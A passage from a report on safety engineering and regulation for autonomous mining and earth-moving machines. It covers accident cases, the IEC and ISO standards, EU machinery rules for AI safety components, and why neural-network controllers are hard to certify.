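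In another restart, in February 2019, an autonomous truck hit a parked truck that its lidar had detected. According to a news report that Burgess-Limerick and colleagues cite, the autonomous truck was reversing when it lost its Wi-Fi connection and stopped. When the connection returned, the lidar detected the parked truck behind it, and the autonomous truck stayed where it was before reversing into the parked truck. The mining company's chief executive said that the autonomous system had not failed, but Burgess-Limerick and colleagues think that some kind of communications failure occurred.

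An FMEA could easily miss accidents like these because it starts from broken parts. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues recommend adding methods such as System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which starts from the commands in a system. For example, engineers would list the circumstances in which the command "resume" could cause harm, including when a person is standing near the truck, a danger they could find without assuming any fault.

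None of these incidents involved a false shortage. A haul truck carries what an excavator loads into it and does not determine how much material the site needs. If a more autonomous machine fetched too much gravel without hitting anything, a mine might record it as a production loss or not at all.

### What the rules require

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety functions. It covers the whole chain from the sensor to the valve or brake, so a sensor fault counts as a failure of the safety function. The standard sets four integrity levels for rarely needed safeguards, based on how likely they are to fail when needed. Level 2 requires a probability between 0.1 and 1 percent, and level 3 between 0.01 and 0.1 percent. By the calculation above, a single switch tested yearly would meet the level 2 figure, and the pair with shared failures would barely meet the level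 3 figure. A safeguard must also meet the standard's requirements for design and development.

ISO 13849 applies similar reasoning to machine control systems. It has five performance levels, from a to e, based largely on the rate of dangerous failures per hour. It also sorts designs into categories. In category 3, for example, no single fault may disable the safety function, and the designer must take measures against common-cause failures.

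Earth-moving machines have their own series of standards, ISO 19014. Its new part 2, ISO's *Earth-moving machinery* (2026), covers how to evaluate the performance level that a safety control system achieves. The final draft of part 5, ISO's *Earth-moving machinery* (2026), lists the level required for each function and type of machine. iTeh's *ISO/TC 127/SC 2/WG 24* gives the scope of a software standard on hazards from incorrect outputs in response to a control system's inputs. A pump controller that opens a valve because a stuck gauge reads low has given the correct output for its input, so software checks alone would not show whether the machine is safe when its gauge fails.

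ISO 17757, the standard for autonomous machines, sets safety criteria for the machines and their associated systems and infrastructure, including hardware and software (ISO, *Earth-moving machinery and mining*, 2019). ISO confirmed it without changes in 2024. Its broad scope suits the accident record, in which maps and radio networks caused more problems than sensors.

In the European Union, Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 replaces the older Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, a date corrected from 14 January according to IBF Solutions' list of corrections. Annex III requires manufacturers to design control systems so that a fault in their hardware or logic does not create a hazardous situation. If a system's behaviour can evolve by itself, the machine must also stay within its defined task and movement space. This is a legal form of bounded autonomy, but the protection depends on how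 the manufacturer defines the task. For example, if the task is to fetch gravel whenever stocks are low, a robot that fetches gravel because of a false low-stock reading is still within its task.

Regulation 2026/1744, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), is an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026. Previously, a machine with AI in a safety function could have come under both the Machinery Regulation and the EU's AI Act. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the technical requirements for such AI will move into the Machinery Regulation, and the European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add them. Until then, manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act to show that they comply.

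The new requirements will apply to few machines at first. A British government memorandum, included in the Northern Ireland Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), sets out two conditions. The AI must either serve as a safety component or be able to endanger health and safety if it fails, and the machine must already be of a type that needs an outside assessment. AI that only improves performance or automates work does not count. A network that detects people near an excavator could meet the first condition, but a planner that might order too much mortar probably would not.

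Western Australia leaves more to the mine operator. Its 2015 code of practice, as quoted by Australia's Mining Monthly, calls for operators to identify and control all hazards of autonomous mining and to keep driverless and manned machines apart where possible. It ranks measures that remove or reduce a danger above those that rely on people following procedures. Peter O'Loughlin, a senior inspector, argued that basing regulation on risk rather than detailed rules leaves room for the technology to develop. However, an operator can misjudge the risk. Before the accident, the Wilpinjong mine, which is under New South Wales law, had considered collision avoidance for its manned machines and decided that it was not reasonably practicable.

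### Why learned controllers are harder to assess

A failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) of a level sensor lists a few ways the sensor can fail, such as sticking, drifting or becoming disconnected. There is no comparable list for a neural network that processes images, because its behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers set in training, and engineers usually can't work out from those numbers which images will make it fail.

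The reliability formula does not suit neural networks well either. It describes parts that break at random, whereas a network that misjudges a dusty image will misjudge the same image every time. Running the same network on two computers protects against a broken computer but not against the network's own mistakes, because both copies make them.

Testing alone would take too long to show that a machine meets performance level d of ISO 13849, which requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. To show this with 95 percent confidence, a manufacturer would need about 3 million hours of operation without a dangerous failure. A hundred machines working around the clock would take nearly three and a half years. If developers retrained the network in the meantime, they could not simply count the earlier hours toward the new version. Small changes in the input can also matter, as image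 compression did in the LIBERO-MOR tests.

In *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026) assessed how close robotic foundation models are to industrial use. These are broadly trained networks, including vision-language-action models, that developers can adapt to many tasks and robots. The researchers evaluated 324 models that can handle objects against 149 criteria they had drawn up, covering both the models and the support around them. Even the best models met only a fraction of the criteria, and they tended to do well in only a few areas. Kube and colleagues conclude that progress depends less on benchmark scores than on building safety, fast response and robust perception into systems that people can audit.

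That conclusion fits the experiments with frozen and displaced cameras, but the survey did not test sensor faults. The researchers used a language model to help make the 48,276 individual judgements, and checked them against those of experts. They describe the method as conservative, so a surveyed model may have been marked as failing some criteria because its developers had not published the evidence. The survey covers robots that handle objects, not excavators or haul trucks.

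Standards for learned components are still incomplete. ISO (2021) published guidance on machine learning in machinery that excludes safety-related sensors with AI. A committee draft from May 2026, ISO's *Earth moving machinery*, covers the safety of the intended functionality, which concerns hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as when a working camera cannot see through dust. A separate working draft, ISO's *Earth-moving machinery*, proposes using human-factors methods to verify automated controls that replace or improve on an operator's performance. It calls some of these "indeterminate safety control systems".

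A manufacturer can assign the safety function to a runtime monitor with its own sensor instead of to the network. Engineers can then apply the established methods to the monitor without having to prove that the network is always right. This works well for collisions, because a monitor can measure the distance to a person. It does not automatically cover false shortages, where a faulty reading leads the machine to take more material than it needs. If a surplus of gravel endangers nobody, no safety standard requires a monitor for it. A site operator who wants protection can write it into the purchase contract, for example by limiting how much material the machine may take during a test with a stuck gauge.
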